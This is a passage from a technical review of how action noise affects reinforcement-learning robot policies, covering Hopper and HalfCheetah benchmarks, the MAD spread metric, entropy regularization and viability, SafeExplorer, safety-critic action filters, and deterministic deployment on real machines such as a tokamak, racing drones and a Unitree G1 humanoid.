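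A noise test involves both kinds of uncertainty. An engineer may not know how noisy a motor will be, which more measurements would settle, so the plot shows results at many noise levels. Even at a known level, some episodes go worse than others by chance, and this variation would remain however much the engineer measured. The worst-tenth mean and the failure rate describe this second kind of uncertainty, so plotting either one against the noise level covers both kinds.

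Estimating these measures takes more data than estimating the mean. With 100 episodes, the worst tenth is only ten episodes. A policy with a 3 percent failure rate still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 episodes without a fall. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 episodes without a fall.

The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of training runs, is common in reinforcement learning because a few unusual runs can't distort it. Herremans and colleagues reject it for robustness tests, arguing that discarding outliers makes results look too good. If two of ten trained networks collapse to zero under noise and eight still earn 3,000 points, the ordinary mean is 2,400, but the interquartile mean is 3,000 and leaves out the collapses that a noise test should measure.

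### Why Hopper and HalfCheetah can rank policies differently

HalfCheetah rewards forward speed and penalizes large torques, and its episodes always run to the time limit. The cheetah loses some distance when it stumbles but can keep running, whereas a fall in Hopper ends the episode.

The return in Hopper can therefore drop suddenly as noise increases. With a 0.01 percent chance of falling on each step, 90 percent of episodes reach the limit of 1,000 steps. With a 0.1 percent chance, 37 percent do, and with a 1 percent chance, almost none do. For a hopper that earns 3 points a step, the average returns at these three chances of falling are about 2,850, 1,900 and 300.

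Suppose that, under noise, a fast policy moves at 3 metres per second and has a 0.2 percent chance of falling per step, while a slower one moves at 1.5 metres per second and has a 0.01 percent chance. Suppose also that the torque penalty is small enough to ignore.

- Under Hopper's rules, the fast policy earns 4 points a step for an average of 432 steps, or about 1,730. The careful one earns 2.5 points for 952 steps, or about 2,380.
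- If a fall instead costs 100 steps without progress, and there is no reward for staying upright, the fast policy earns about 2,500 and the careful one about 1,500.

The ranking reverses, although neither policy has changed. A result on HalfCheetah alone is thus poor evidence about whether a policy avoids falls.

Humanoid, at the other extreme, mainly rewards staying upright. According to the Farama Foundation, the robot receives 5 points for every step on which its torso stays between 1 and 2 metres high, and 1.25 points for each metre per second of speed. At a walk of 1 metre per second, four fifths of its reward before penalties comes from staying up. Mean return on Humanoid therefore mostly measures how long the robot survives.

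### Reporting the spread of a fixed policy's returns

Flageat and colleagues proposed in 2023 that researchers report the spread of one policy's returns as well as their average. They call a policy "reproducible" if it performs similarly each time it runs. This differs from the more familiar question of whether an algorithm gives similar results when retrained with another random seed.

Their main measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To calculate it, one finds the median return, then the distance of every return from that median, then the median of those distances. Half of the episodes lie within one MAD of the median. They also suggest the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. To combine performance and spread in a single score, they use a lower confidence bound:

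score = mean return − k × MAD.

The user picks k according to how much they value consistency, and k = 0 gives back the mean return.

Flageat and colleagues tested SAC, TD3 and two versions of evolution strategies, a method that tries many random changes to the network's weights and moves towards the ones that score well. The second version, R-ES, also rewards consistency directly: it runs each candidate 32 times and penalizes the standard deviation of the returns. The tasks were Ant and HalfCheetah in Brax, a different physics simulator from MuJoCo. Each trained policy ran for 256 episodes, with ten training seeds per algorithm and the same noise in training and testing. With action noise, they obtained these results:

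| Algorithm | Ant: mean return | Ant: MAD | HalfCheetah: mean return | HalfCheetah: MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 6,752 | 119 | 4,701 | 210 |
| TD3 | 5,003 | 108 | 3,462 | 139 |
| Evolution strategies | 4,349 | 0.9 | 2,213 | 182 |
| R-ES | 4,790 | 0.6 | 2,819 | 134 |

On Ant, the evolution strategies were far more consistent but had lower returns. On HalfCheetah, the difference in consistency was much smaller, and TD3 had almost the same MAD as R-ES and a higher mean return.

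The practical importance of the Ant result depends on k. SAC was already fairly consistent, with a MAD of less than 2 percent of its mean return. From the figures in the table, R-ES overtakes SAC only when k exceeds about 16, which means counting one point of MAD as worse than losing 16 points of average return. Flageat and colleagues' table of scores uses k = 2,000 for Ant, which gives SAC a score of about −232,000. R-ES overtakes TD3 when k is about 2, a much more ordinary value.

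MAD also has a serious weakness for safety, as the paper's opening example shows. A cooking robot makes a superb breakfast 85 percent of the time and burns the eggs the other 15 percent, while a second robot always makes a decent one. If the superb breakfast is worth 100 points, the burnt one 0 and the decent one 85, both robots average 85. The first robot's median is 100, and most of its returns equal the median, so its MAD is 0, as is its interquartile range. The two robots therefore have the same lower confidence bound, and the second robot's would be lower than the first's if its breakfasts varied even slightly.

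The standard deviation would show the difference, at 36 points for the first robot and 0 for the second. Flageat and colleagues chose MAD because a few outliers can distort an estimate from a small number of episodes, but testers looking for falls are often looking for those outliers. They found similar trends when they repeated their analysis with the standard deviation, so MAD's insensitivity to outliers probably doesn't explain the ranking of their algorithms.

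They also measured how much behavior varied, for example in how long each of Ant's feet touched the ground. Two episodes can earn the same return with different gaits, and that difference may matter to a person working near the robot.

### The action-robust DDPG experiments

In 2019, Tessler and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on agents trained against an adversary. They built a DDPG agent for each of their two models, with a replacement version for the probabilistic model and a blending version for the noisy one.

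They tuned both versions on Hopper, trying five adversary strengths (from 0.01 to 0.2), four ratios of agent updates to adversary updates, and three kinds of exploration, for a total of 60 combinations per version. They trained each combination with five seeds and tested each final policy for 100 episodes, without the adversary and with hopper masses not used in training.

The replacement version responded predictably to tuning, performing best with an adversary strength between 0.1 and 0.15 and worse on either side. The blending version often scored as well, but small changes in its settings could change the results drastically. Tessler and colleagues then used one setting of each version on other MuJoCo tasks, with a strength of 0.1 for both. They tested the policies with changed masses and with replacement noise, which replaced the chosen action with a random one with a given probability.

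In most tasks, both versions beat ordinary DDPG under these disturbances. They also did better without any disturbance, which is surprising for agents trained for worst-case disturbances. Neither version outperformed the other in every task.

The replacement version failed on InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, and did worse there than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit the pendulum, or that an adversary of that strength may prevent the agent from ever learning to balance. The second explanation resembles the result on the cliff grid with 30 percent random moves, where the best policy under the noise never headed for the goal.

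The gains in tests without disturbances may come partly from better exploration. When Tessler and colleagues removed all exploration noise from the replacement version, it still beat their DDPG baseline on Hopper, because the adversary's interference provided enough variety. They also tried letting the agent collect data undisturbed while its learning updates still assumed an adversary. The blending version kept most of its advantage, so the altered objective seems to matter more for it than the disturbed data, whereas the replacement version needed both.

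This makes it hard to credit the replacement version's success to worst-case training alone. Training ordinary DDPG with random replacement at the same rate would show how much an adversary helps beyond random noise. The tests also used random disturbances and new masses, so they don't show how the policies perform against a deliberate adversary.

### Later tests and Robust Gymnasium

Herremans and colleagues modified a method that learns its own simulator and trains SAC inside it. They added a second model that shifts the simulator's predictions towards outcomes with lower returns, within a limit on how far the predictions may depart from the original ones. They compared the modified and original methods on InvertedPendulum, Hopper and Walker2d, using the same three seeds. The modified method was more robust to increasing action noise and, in most tests, to changes in mass or friction. Three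 seeds is a small sample for this kind of test, since performance may collapse for some trained networks but not others.

Their noise scale is ambiguous. They write the training noise as N(0, 0.005) and describe the corresponding figure for the pendulum, 0.2, as a variance. If 0.005 is also a variance, the standard deviation is about 0.07, and a tenfold multiplier raises it to 0.7. If 0.005 is already a standard deviation, the same multiplier raises it to only 0.05.

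Gu and colleagues released Robust Gymnasium in 2025 to replace such one-off tests with a common set of disturbances. The suite covers more than sixty tasks, including eleven from Gymnasium's MuJoCo set. A tester can disturb the state or reward the agent observes, the agent's action, or the environment. The default random disturbances are Gaussian and uniform noise. They can act on every step, at fixed intervals or at random moments, and a tester can combine several.

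Gu and colleagues evaluated PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah with Gaussian action noise of 0.1 and 0.15, or 10 and 15 percent of the torque limit. Performance dropped quickly as the noise increased, and it dropped more when the noise was added only at test time. This agrees with the argument that a policy can adapt to noise present during training. However, two noise levels aren't enough to show where performance collapses, and HalfCheetah gives little information about falls.

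The reported losses are similar in a version of HalfCheetah where two agents control three joints each. The suite allows noise to be added to just one agent, which resembles a robot with one faulty leg more closely than equal noise on every joint does.

In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues used Walker2d with added safety limits, which can cover speed and falling. They compared two algorithms that trade reward against those limits, CRPO and PCRPO, with action noise of 0.15 and 0.3 in both training and testing. CRPO deteriorated quickly, but PCRPO did better with noise than without it. Gu and colleagues suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance during training may improve performance, as Tessler and colleagues had found with an adversary. Because the noise was present throughout training, the result doesn't show that a finished PCRPO policy benefits from action noise.

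The suite's main comparison of algorithms designed for robustness changed the environment instead of the actions, so it does not show whether those algorithms tolerate action noise better than PPO or SAC. Gu and colleagues usually score agents by their performance in what they call the original (deployment) environment. They mention as alternatives CVaR and the worst-case or average performance when the environment shifts. Adding a failure rate to the Walker2d and Hopper tests would make the suite more useful for assessing safety.

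Even suites with fixed code leave some ambiguity. Gu and colleagues call the second parameter of their Gaussian a variance when they define the noise on observations, but a standard deviation when they report the experiments. A variance of 0.1 would mean a standard deviation of 0.32. The task version also matters. Tessler and colleagues used Hopper-v2, Herremans and colleagues Hopper-v3, and Gu and colleagues Hopper-v5. The Farama Foundation warns that Humanoid results from before and after one release of Gym aren't comparable, because that release changed the robot model.

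### Action noise and external forces

Robust Gymnasium treats wind as a disturbance of the environment, separate from action noise. The two affect a robot's body differently. The hopper's posture has six coordinates: the torso's horizontal position, height and tilt, and the angles of the three hinges. Its motors act only on the hinges, so noise in the torques can reach the torso only through the leg, whereas a gust can push the torso directly.

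The difference between action noise and an external push, such as a gust, is greatest while the hopper is in the air. Joint torques can then change its posture but not the path of its centre of mass. A push can change that path, and the hopper cannot correct it until its foot touches the ground again. The torque limit also bounds the effect of action noise, but not that of a push.

Randomly replaced actions are only a rough model of a sudden push, partly because the two differ in duration. A push that lasts a fifth of a second covers 25 Hopper steps. If each action has an independent 10 percent chance of replacement, 25 replacements in a row will practically never happen, and the random actions would point in different directions anyway. Holding one wrong action for many steps would imitate a push better, as would applying a force to the torso in the simulator.

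There is some evidence that tolerance of one disturbance carries over to another. Tessler and colleagues trained agents only against altered actions, yet most of them also coped better with changed masses. The overlap has limits, because a heavier torso changes the robot's dynamics the same way on every step, which a policy may be able to compensate for more easily than gusts. Gu and colleagues found that OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, still lost much of its performance on Ant when gravity and wind varied. A claim that a policy is robust should therefore specify the disturbance, its size relative to the robot's limits and how long it lasts.

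## Action noise near failure states

A small risk of failure on each step can make eventual failure likely while barely changing the average discounted return. If a robot has a 0.1 percent chance on each step of taking an action that makes it fall, it has a 63 percent chance of falling within 1,000 steps (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

If the robot earns 1 point per step until it falls and γ is 0.99, its discounted return without the risk of falling is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With a 0.1% risk at each step, it is 1/(1 − 0.999 × 0.99), or about 91. A gait with this risk that earned 1.11 points per step would have a return of about 101, so a learning algorithm would select it over a gait that never falls. Discounting understates the danger because rewards several hundred steps ahead add little to the return, although the robot still has to survive those steps. A penalty of 12 points for falling would reverse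 the ranking in this example.

For the chance of a fall to stay below 1 percent over 1,000 steps, the risk per step must stay below about 1 in 100,000. A designer can make fatal actions rarer or keep the robot away from states where many actions are fatal. Reducing the number of steps that carry a 0.1 percent risk from 1,000 to 50 lowers the total risk to about 5 percent.

### Viable states and actions

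Some states outside the failure set lead into it whatever the agent does. A hopper that is tilting quickly may be unable to recover even before its torso reaches the limit of 0.2 radians. Massiani and colleagues describe this with viability theory. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure indefinitely, and a viable action keeps the system inside the kernel. Failure therefore becomes unavoidable when the agent takes an unviable action inside the kernel, which may happen many steps before the fall.

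When a weak motor balances a pendulum upright, it has less torque to spare as the pendulum tilts further from vertical. In the standard simulated version, holding the pendulum still at an angle θ from vertical takes a torque of 5 sin θ, and the motor can supply at most 2.

- At 5 degrees, holding it takes 0.44, which leaves 1.56 for corrections.
- At 20 degrees, holding it takes 1.71, which leaves 0.29.
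- Beyond about 24 degrees, full torque cannot stop a stationary pendulum from falling further.

If failure means tilting past 90 degrees, a stationary pendulum at 30 degrees is outside the viability kernel while still 60 degrees from failure. A stationary pendulum at 20 degrees is inside the kernel, but a small torque error in the wrong direction uses up most of its margin to the kernel's boundary.

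### Why entropy regularization favors states with many viable actions

A policy that never takes an unviable action can spread its probability only over the viable ones. If a state has n of them, the policy's entropy there is at most ln n:

H(π(· | s)) ≤ ln n.

A policy that chooses only viable actions has an entropy of at most 1.39 nats when four actions are viable, 1.10 when three are and 0 when only one is. Entropy regularization adds α times the entropy to the reward, so the largest bonus this policy can receive is smaller in states with fewer viable actions.

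The size of the loss depends on the temperature. A state's soft value is α ln Σ exp(q/α), summed over the available actions. Suppose the softmax policy would choose a certain action with probability p. Removing that action leaves a fraction 1 − p of the sum, so the soft value falls by

−α ln(1 − p),

if the values of the other actions stay the same. At a low temperature, a poor action might have a probability of 1 percent, and losing it costs only 0.01α. At a very high temperature, four actions have nearly equal probabilities, and losing one costs about 0.29α. Raising the temperature therefore increases both α and the share of probability that the missing action would have had.

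The loss also lowers the value of neighboring states, because their soft values include the entropy the agent expects to collect next. The policy becomes less likely to move towards the edge, but it doesn't rule out such moves, since that would immediately reduce its entropy. The effect fades with distance from the edge.

Massiani and colleagues measure the robustness of a safe policy by its total discounted entropy, which reflects only the actions the policy actually takes. Counting the viable actions in each visited state would be misleading because it would include actions the policy has good reason to avoid. For example, a state might have four viable actions, three of which lead to states where only one viable action remains. A policy that always took the fourth would still get full credit for the other three.

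Total entropy never decreases as the temperature rises. Let G₁ and S₁ be the expected return and total entropy of the best policy at temperature α₁, and G₂ and S₂ those of the best policy at a higher temperature α₂. Each policy is the best one at its own temperature, so

G₁ + α₁S₁ ≥ G₂ + α₁S₂

G₂ + α₂S₂ ≥ G₁ + α₂S₁.

Adding the two lines gives (α₂ − α₁)(S₂ − S₁) ≥ 0, so S₂ is at least as large as S₁. The first line then implies that G₁ is at least as large as G₂. Therefore, when a higher temperature increases entropy, return either falls or stays the same.

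### The fenced cliff

Massiani and colleagues first tested the idea on their fenced grid world, which is small enough that they could calculate the optimal policies without a neural network. The cliff occupies three squares in the middle of the bottom row. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, and every square in the right-hand column is a target. Each move outside the target gives a reward of −1, and γ is 0.95. A fence removes any action that would enter the cliff, so the squares beside the cliff have three actions instead of four.

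After reaching the target, the agent stays there for the rest of the episode without further penalty. All four actions have the same effect there, so it can collect the full entropy bonus of α ln 4 on every step. At moderate temperatures, the most probable route still reaches the target, though it detours away from the fence.

When the objective contains only entropy, the agent's most probable route leads to the target if it starts on the right-hand side, but to the top-left corner, away from the target, if it starts on the left. Passing the cliff would reduce the agent's entropy immediately, and discounting reduces the value of the larger bonus at the target. Too high a temperature can therefore stop the agent from attempting the task.

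### Replacing the fence with a penalty

In most tasks, nothing blocks unviable actions, because the designer doesn't know which actions those are. Designers usually penalize entering the failure set instead. A softmax policy still gives every action some probability, so sampling from it can never be completely safe, though always taking its most probable action can be.

Massiani and colleagues prove two results for finite sets of states and actions with deterministic dynamics. First, for any temperature above zero and any small δ, there is a finite penalty above which the optimal policy gives each unviable action a probability of at most δ throughout the kernel. Second, above a finite penalty, the policy's most probable action is viable in every state of the kernel, so always taking that action from a state in the kernel never leads to failure.

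The proof shows that raising the penalty lowers the soft values of unviable actions without limit. The soft values of viable actions stay above a fixed floor, because after any of them the agent can still follow a safe policy and avoid the penalty. With a large enough penalty, every unviable action therefore has a lower value than every viable one, so none can be the policy's mode.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions at every step, and they are equally good except that one is unviable and immediately incurs a penalty P. Sampling from a softmax policy with temperature α selects the unviable action with probability 1/(1 + exp(P/α)) at each step, while taking the mode never selects it.

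| Penalty P | Temperature α | Unviable action, per step | Failure within 1,000 steps, sampled | Failure when taking the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 1 | 0.1% | 63% | 0% |
| 11.5 | 1 | 0.001% | 1% | 0% |
| 11.5 | 2 | 0.3% | 96% | 0% |
| 23 | 2 | 0.001% | 1% | 0% |

Any positive penalty makes the mode safe in this example, but sampling needs a much larger one. A bound of δ = 0.001 applies to each step, so it still allows the 63 percent risk in the first row. The penalty must also grow with the temperature α, so one that works at one temperature may be too small at a higher one. In the proof, a sufficient penalty has the form A + Bα, where A and B depend on the task and B also grows as δ shrinks.

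A large enough finite penalty for failure gives the same optimal policies as forbidding failure, provided there is no entropy regularization. Entropy regularization makes the match approximate for any finite penalty, but raising the penalty can make it arbitrarily close.

The necessary penalty also depends on how long the system takes to fail after the fatal action. If failure comes 50 steps later and the discount factor γ is 0.95, discounting reduces the penalty to about 8 percent of its original value, so it must be about 13 times as large to have the same effect. Applying the penalty earlier, for example when a robot starts to tip, reduces this problem. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can make a neural network's value estimates numerically unstable.

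The unfenced cliff shows why a fixed penalty fails when the temperature is high enough. After the agent enters the cliff and receives the penalty, it stays there forever, with four equivalent actions and no further penalty. Apart from that one penalty, the cliff is as good as the target, and it is closer. As the temperature rises, the entropy available in the cliff eventually outweighs any fixed penalty.

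### The Pendulum and Hopper tests

Massiani and colleagues then trained SAC on modified versions of the Pendulum and Hopper tasks. They trained 25 networks at each of ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, adding no action noise during training. At test time, they ran each policy's mode for 100 episodes at each noise level, adding uniform noise between −ε and ε to the action on every step. An episode succeeded if the system stayed out of the failure set.

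The pendulum starts upright and fails if it tilts by 90 degrees or more, which incurs a penalty of 90. The reward is minus the squared distance from a target angle of 40 degrees, which the motor is too weak to hold. The agent gains by leaning towards the target, but leaning too far makes a fall inevitable. Without a penalty, an agent could do better by falling at once, because ending the episode avoids further negative rewards. The penalty has to outweigh that benefit. Standing upright forever gives a discounted return of about −49 if the angles are in radians, as in the standard task.

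The hopper task keeps its usual reward and definition of a fall but adds a penalty for falling. The paper's text gives this penalty as 500, but its table of settings gives 300.

The table shows average success rates at five of the temperatures. The noise levels are fractions of each task's torque limit, so 50 percent means ε = 1 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the hopper.

| Training temperature | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, 50% | Pendulum, 100% | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, 50% | Hopper, 100% |
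|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 96% | 0% | 92% | 35% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

Testing the pendulum policies without noise hides how fragile some of them are. All ten temperatures give perfect success in those tests, but under 50 percent noise, the success rate rises from 16 percent at temperature 0.1 to 96 percent at 0.2. As the margin calculation predicts, policies at higher temperatures hold the pendulum closer to upright, where more torque remains for corrections.

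On the hopper, the gain between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.8 is also far too large to be chance. If the risk of failure were the same on every step and in every network, success rates of 31 and 92 percent over 1,000 steps would correspond to risks of about 0.12 and 0.008 percent per step. At 50 percent noise, success fell from 67 percent at a temperature of 0.4 to 54 percent at 0.5, but this drop could easily be chance.

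Success rates also varied widely between hopper networks. At a temperature of 1.0 without noise, the success rate averaged 89 percent with a standard deviation of 29 points. This deviation is close to the largest possible for that average, so a few networks probably fell in nearly every episode and the rest in almost none. Massiani and colleagues attribute the variation to training runs that ended in poor solutions. Too small a penalty could also have contributed, since the penalty stayed fixed as the temperature rose, but they did not vary it on the hopper.

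#### Slower gaits and standing still

In both tasks, the more robust policies earned lower returns. The pendulum leaned less towards its target, and the hopper learned a smaller, slower gait. At high temperatures, some networks made the hopper stand still and collect only the reward for staying upright.

Standing still counts as success in this test, so the success rates at high temperatures combine networks that hop robustly with networks that don't hop at all. Reporting the rate only for networks that exceed a minimum speed would show how much of the gain comes from hopping. A designer might accept a stationary robot as a safe fallback, but not as evidence that the robot can walk safely.

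Ending the episode at a fall may also have affected the results. Massiani and colleagues argue that it acts as an extra penalty because the agent can collect no more entropy. This is true for a finite set of actions, whose entropy is never negative. But the entropy of continuous torques can be negative, as it is for a Gaussian with a standard deviation below about 0.24. If the hopper's policy became that narrow in each torque, a fall would end entropy losses instead of bonuses, and the explicit penalty would have to offset that benefit too.

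### What the theory does not prove about noise

The proofs establish that the mode is safe when its actions reach the system unchanged, but they don't cover actions altered by noise. In two simulated tasks, the mode tolerated more noise at higher temperatures, and Massiani and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem doesn't provide one, since it concerns return under sampled execution.

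A general proof is difficult partly because entropy reflects how many actions are viable, but not how close the chosen action is to an unviable one. Suppose torques run from −1 to 1. In state A, every torque below 0.5 is viable, and the mode is 0.45. In state B, torques between −0.5 and 0.5 are viable, and the mode is 0. State A has more viable actions, but its mode is only 0.05 from the nearest unviable torque, compared with 0.5 in state B.

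| Noise | Chance of an unviable action in A | Chance of an unviable action in B |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement, uniform over all torques | 25% | 50% |
| Added noise, uniform between −0.2 and 0.2 | 37.5% | 0% |

State A is safer if a fault replaces the action with a random one, while state B is safer if a motor adds small errors. A theorem linking entropy to the safety of the mode would therefore need to specify the type of noise. Massiani and colleagues suggest looking for a noise model that the mode is robust to.

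Their theorems also concern exact optimal policies with finitely many actions, whereas the Pendulum and Hopper policies are neural networks that output continuous torques. If the test code used the tanh of the Gaussian's mean, as is common, it didn't run the true mode. The two differ most for wide distributions, which higher temperatures tend to produce. The noise tests are still valid evidence about the actions the policies took, but they don't test the theorem about the mode.

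### SafeExplorer: retraining at each noise level

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) pairs the policy being trained with a separate recovery controller to reduce falls during training. When the robot leaves a region around its normal upright posture, the recovery controller takes over until the robot returns to that region or falls. The region starts small and grows during training, so the policy gradually gets more freedom.

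When a recovery controller intervenes, it biases PPO's update, because PPO assumes that the policy being trained chose every action in the data. The usual correction divides that policy's probability density for each recovery action by the recovery controller's density. A deterministic controller has no density, so the ratio is undefined. SafeExplorer instead leaves the recovery steps out of the policy update but still includes their outcomes in the estimated returns. This is valid because the recovery controller's choices don't depend on the parameters being trained. The policy also learns to imitate recovery actions, but only from successful recoveries.

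Daneshmand and colleagues used a modified HalfCheetah in which an episode ends if the torso rises or sinks too far or pitches by more than about 90 degrees. In their main comparison, without added noise, SafeExplorer averaged 15 falls per training run and ordinary PPO averaged 3,899. Training SafeExplorer's recovery controller caused another 168 falls, and including them reduces the advantage over PPO from about 255-fold to 21-fold.

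For the noise test, ten new networks were trained at each of four noise levels, for 8 million steps per network. Gaussian noise affected every action, including those of the recovery controller. The table gives means and standard deviations across the ten runs at each level.

| Noise standard deviation | Reward | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 ± 1,062 | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 ± 587 | 182 ± 267 |
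| 0.10 | 2,813 ± 981 | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 ± 542 | 1,659 ± 1,807 |

The noise-free runs had more falls than those in the main comparison, partly because the safe region was larger and the recovery controller therefore intervened later. Noise of 0.05 made little difference. At 0.10, the drop in reward was nearly four times its standard error, while the rise in falls was less than twice its standard error, so the evidence is stronger for the drop in reward. At 0.20, the average number of falls rose tenfold, but the standard deviation exceeded the mean, so a few runs probably accounted for most of the falls.

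These falls happened during training. Eight million steps contain at least 8,000 episodes, because an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. Falls therefore ended at most about 2 percent of episodes without noise and 21 percent with noise of 0.20. The policy was improving throughout training and sampling its actions, so the finished policy could fall less often than these averages suggest.

The test also does not show what caused the falls. Noise may have pushed the robot out of the safe region more often, made the recoveries fail, or slowed learning. Daneshmand and colleagues note that noise of 0.20 is comparable in size to the recovery controller's actions, which suggests that the recoveries failed. In a separate experiment on Walker2D, weak recovery controllers led to roughly three times as many falls as PPO without recovery.

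Finished HalfCheetah policies, run deterministically with the recovery controller switched off, earned an average reward of 4,585. This was close to the noise-free training result, so the policies had learned to run largely unaided. Adding action noise to that test would measure how robust the finished policies are to it. Training ordinary PPO at the same noise levels would show whether SafeExplorer keeps its advantage over PPO.

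### A safety critic that looks ahead

A controller can also correct risky actions individually, without handing over to a second policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with PPO and a filter that makes such corrections. The filter's safety critic is a neural network that predicts whether the robot will avoid a fall over the next H steps.

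The training labels come from recorded episodes. A step is labeled safe if no fall occurs in the next H steps and unsafe otherwise. Unsafe examples get less weight when the fall is farther away, because later events may have caused it. The critic therefore effectively estimates viability over a short range. With H = 25, or half a second, a state that inevitably leads to a fall 30 steps later is still labeled safe.

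The method works in three steps:

1. Five critics estimate the safety of the proposed action. The filter averages the most pessimistic predictions, so one overconfident critic has less influence.
2. The filter checks whether the safety score would fall too fast. With the published settings, the part of the score above a threshold of 0.5 may shrink by at most half per step. A score of 0.9 may drop to 0.7, for example, but no lower.
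3. If the proposed action breaks this rule, the filter makes the smallest change that should satisfy it, using a linear approximation of the critic.

If the score would fall short by c, and the vector a contains the rate at which the score changes with each action component, the correction is

c a / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ).

Here σ measures the disagreement among the critics, and λ is 1,000. With two action components, rates of 0.3 and 0.4, and a shortfall of 0.1, the changes are about 0.12 and 0.16. Disagreement makes the correction smaller, which seems risky in unfamiliar states. But with λ this large, disagreement has almost no effect unless the rates are close to zero.

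#### Results under large, intermittent noise

Ju and colleagues tested the system with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was fixed at 50 percent of the action range, and varied the probability that noise occurred. On a scale from −1 to 1, the range is 2, so the standard deviation would be 1.0. This is five times the largest value in the SafeExplorer test, but the noise did not affect every step. Noise of 1.0 on 4 percent of steps has the same root-mean-square size as noise of 0.20 on every step, but it causes rare, severe errors instead of constant small ones.

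PPO without a filter succeeded far less often even when noise was rare. Adding a filter that looks only one step ahead helped, and the receding-horizon critic did best as noise became more frequent. The differences were larger on uneven ground, which the robot had not encountered in training. Ju and colleagues report these results in curves and text but give no table of success rates, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge precisely.

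With a horizon of H = 1, the critic missed slowly developing falls. With H = 50, it was harder to train and sometimes overcautious, which lowered the return. The paper recommends 25 steps, although its table of settings lists 5.

A longer warning didn't clearly help against action noise. Ju and colleagues also trained a filter using a fall predictor modeled on SafeFall, an earlier method for humanoid robots. In a test with external pushes on flat ground, their own critic detected falls about 30 steps in advance, compared with about 12 for the SafeFall-style predictor. Their critic gave better results under pushes, but the two performed similarly under action noise. This may be because a push sets off a gradual loss of balance, while a badly wrong action needs correcting immediately.

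It also matters whether the noise enters before or after the filter. Ju and colleagues describe their noise as imitating a poor policy. They compare their main critic, which takes the proposed action as an input, with one that uses a simulator to predict the next state. The second version did better under frequent noise, which they attribute to large, noisy actions disturbing the critic that receives them directly. This explanation implies that the noise entered before the filter. If so, the filter had a chance to correct each wrong action before it reached the robot. A faulty motor would introduce its error after the filter, which could then respond only to the robot's next state.

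### What each type of noise test measures

The three studies differ in more than their algorithms:

| Study | Action noise in training | Action noise at test | Protection while running | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massiani and colleagues | None | Uniform, on every step | None | Episodes without failure |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | Gaussian, on every step | No separate noise test | Recovery controller | Reward and falls during training |
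| Ju and colleagues | None listed, but varied physics, delays and pushes | Large Gaussian, on some steps | Action filter | Success rate and return |

Adding noise only at test time, as in the Pendulum and Hopper tests, gives the most direct evidence of how a deterministic policy will perform on an imperfect motor, provided the noise resembles the motor's errors. Both tests support using a moderately high temperature, even if the designer turns sampling off afterwards.

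Applying noise during training, as in the SafeExplorer test, also lets researchers count the failures that learning causes. That total matters if the robot trains on real hardware, where every fall can cause damage.

A test with a filter or recovery controller measures the whole system, so a high success rate may hide a policy that would fall without help. This is a concern if the filter can malfunction or misjudge unfamiliar ground. Running the same frozen policy with the filter on and off, and with noise added before and after the filter, would show how much the filter contributes and which errors it corrects. If it helps only when noise enters before it, it protects against bad commands but not against errors in how the motors carry them out.

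## Evidence from physical robots and deployed controllers

Engineers who train a stochastic policy for a physical machine usually run its mean action, and they rarely report trying sampled actions on the same machine. The text *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that using the mean isn't generally equivalent to sampling and recommends evaluating deployment behavior directly.

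### What ran on the machines

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. In 2022, a neural network trained in a simulator controlled the coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland, setting their voltages 10,000 times a second. During training, the agent sampled each coil's voltage from a Gaussian. On the tokamak, the controller applied the mean of each Gaussian instead, because its developers considered randomness useful only for exploration. They checked the deterministic version in simulation and then removed the standard deviations from the compiled code, which had to compute each action within 50 microseconds. The controller worked in the experiments, but the deployed code could not sample voltages for comparison.

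In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe Swift, a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They trained its policy with PPO, which samples actions during training. They write that only the policy network runs on the drone in deployment, which does not establish whether it used the mean action or a sampled one. An earlier project, *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), used a deterministic run of its own policy to plan a four-lap path, and a separate controller then steered a real drone using that path. The drone reached 60 kilometres per hour but strayed far from the path, even though the plan was deterministic.

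*Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained a deterministic policy from the start, partly because a stochastic one could give "poor and unpredictable performance" in flight. This concern does not rule out stochastic training, because the policy can be run without sampling afterward. Mahran and colleagues trained a policy with sampling, then flew their simulated quadcopter using the policy's mean action.

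*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), a study of four-legged robots, trained PPO policies with a fixed standard deviation of e^−2.5, about 0.08, and used the mean action in testing.

Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *NFPO*, tested both deterministic and sampled execution on hardware. They trained two policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, one to walk under joystick control and one to dance. Each policy set targets for the robot's 29 joints 50 times a second, and a simpler controller converted these into torques. They found deterministic execution more stable and smoother than sampling, but they don't report the number of trials, the rate of falls or a measure of smoothness. This is a useful expert observation, but it doesn't establish how much sampling would increase the risk of a fall.

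### What independent noise does to motors

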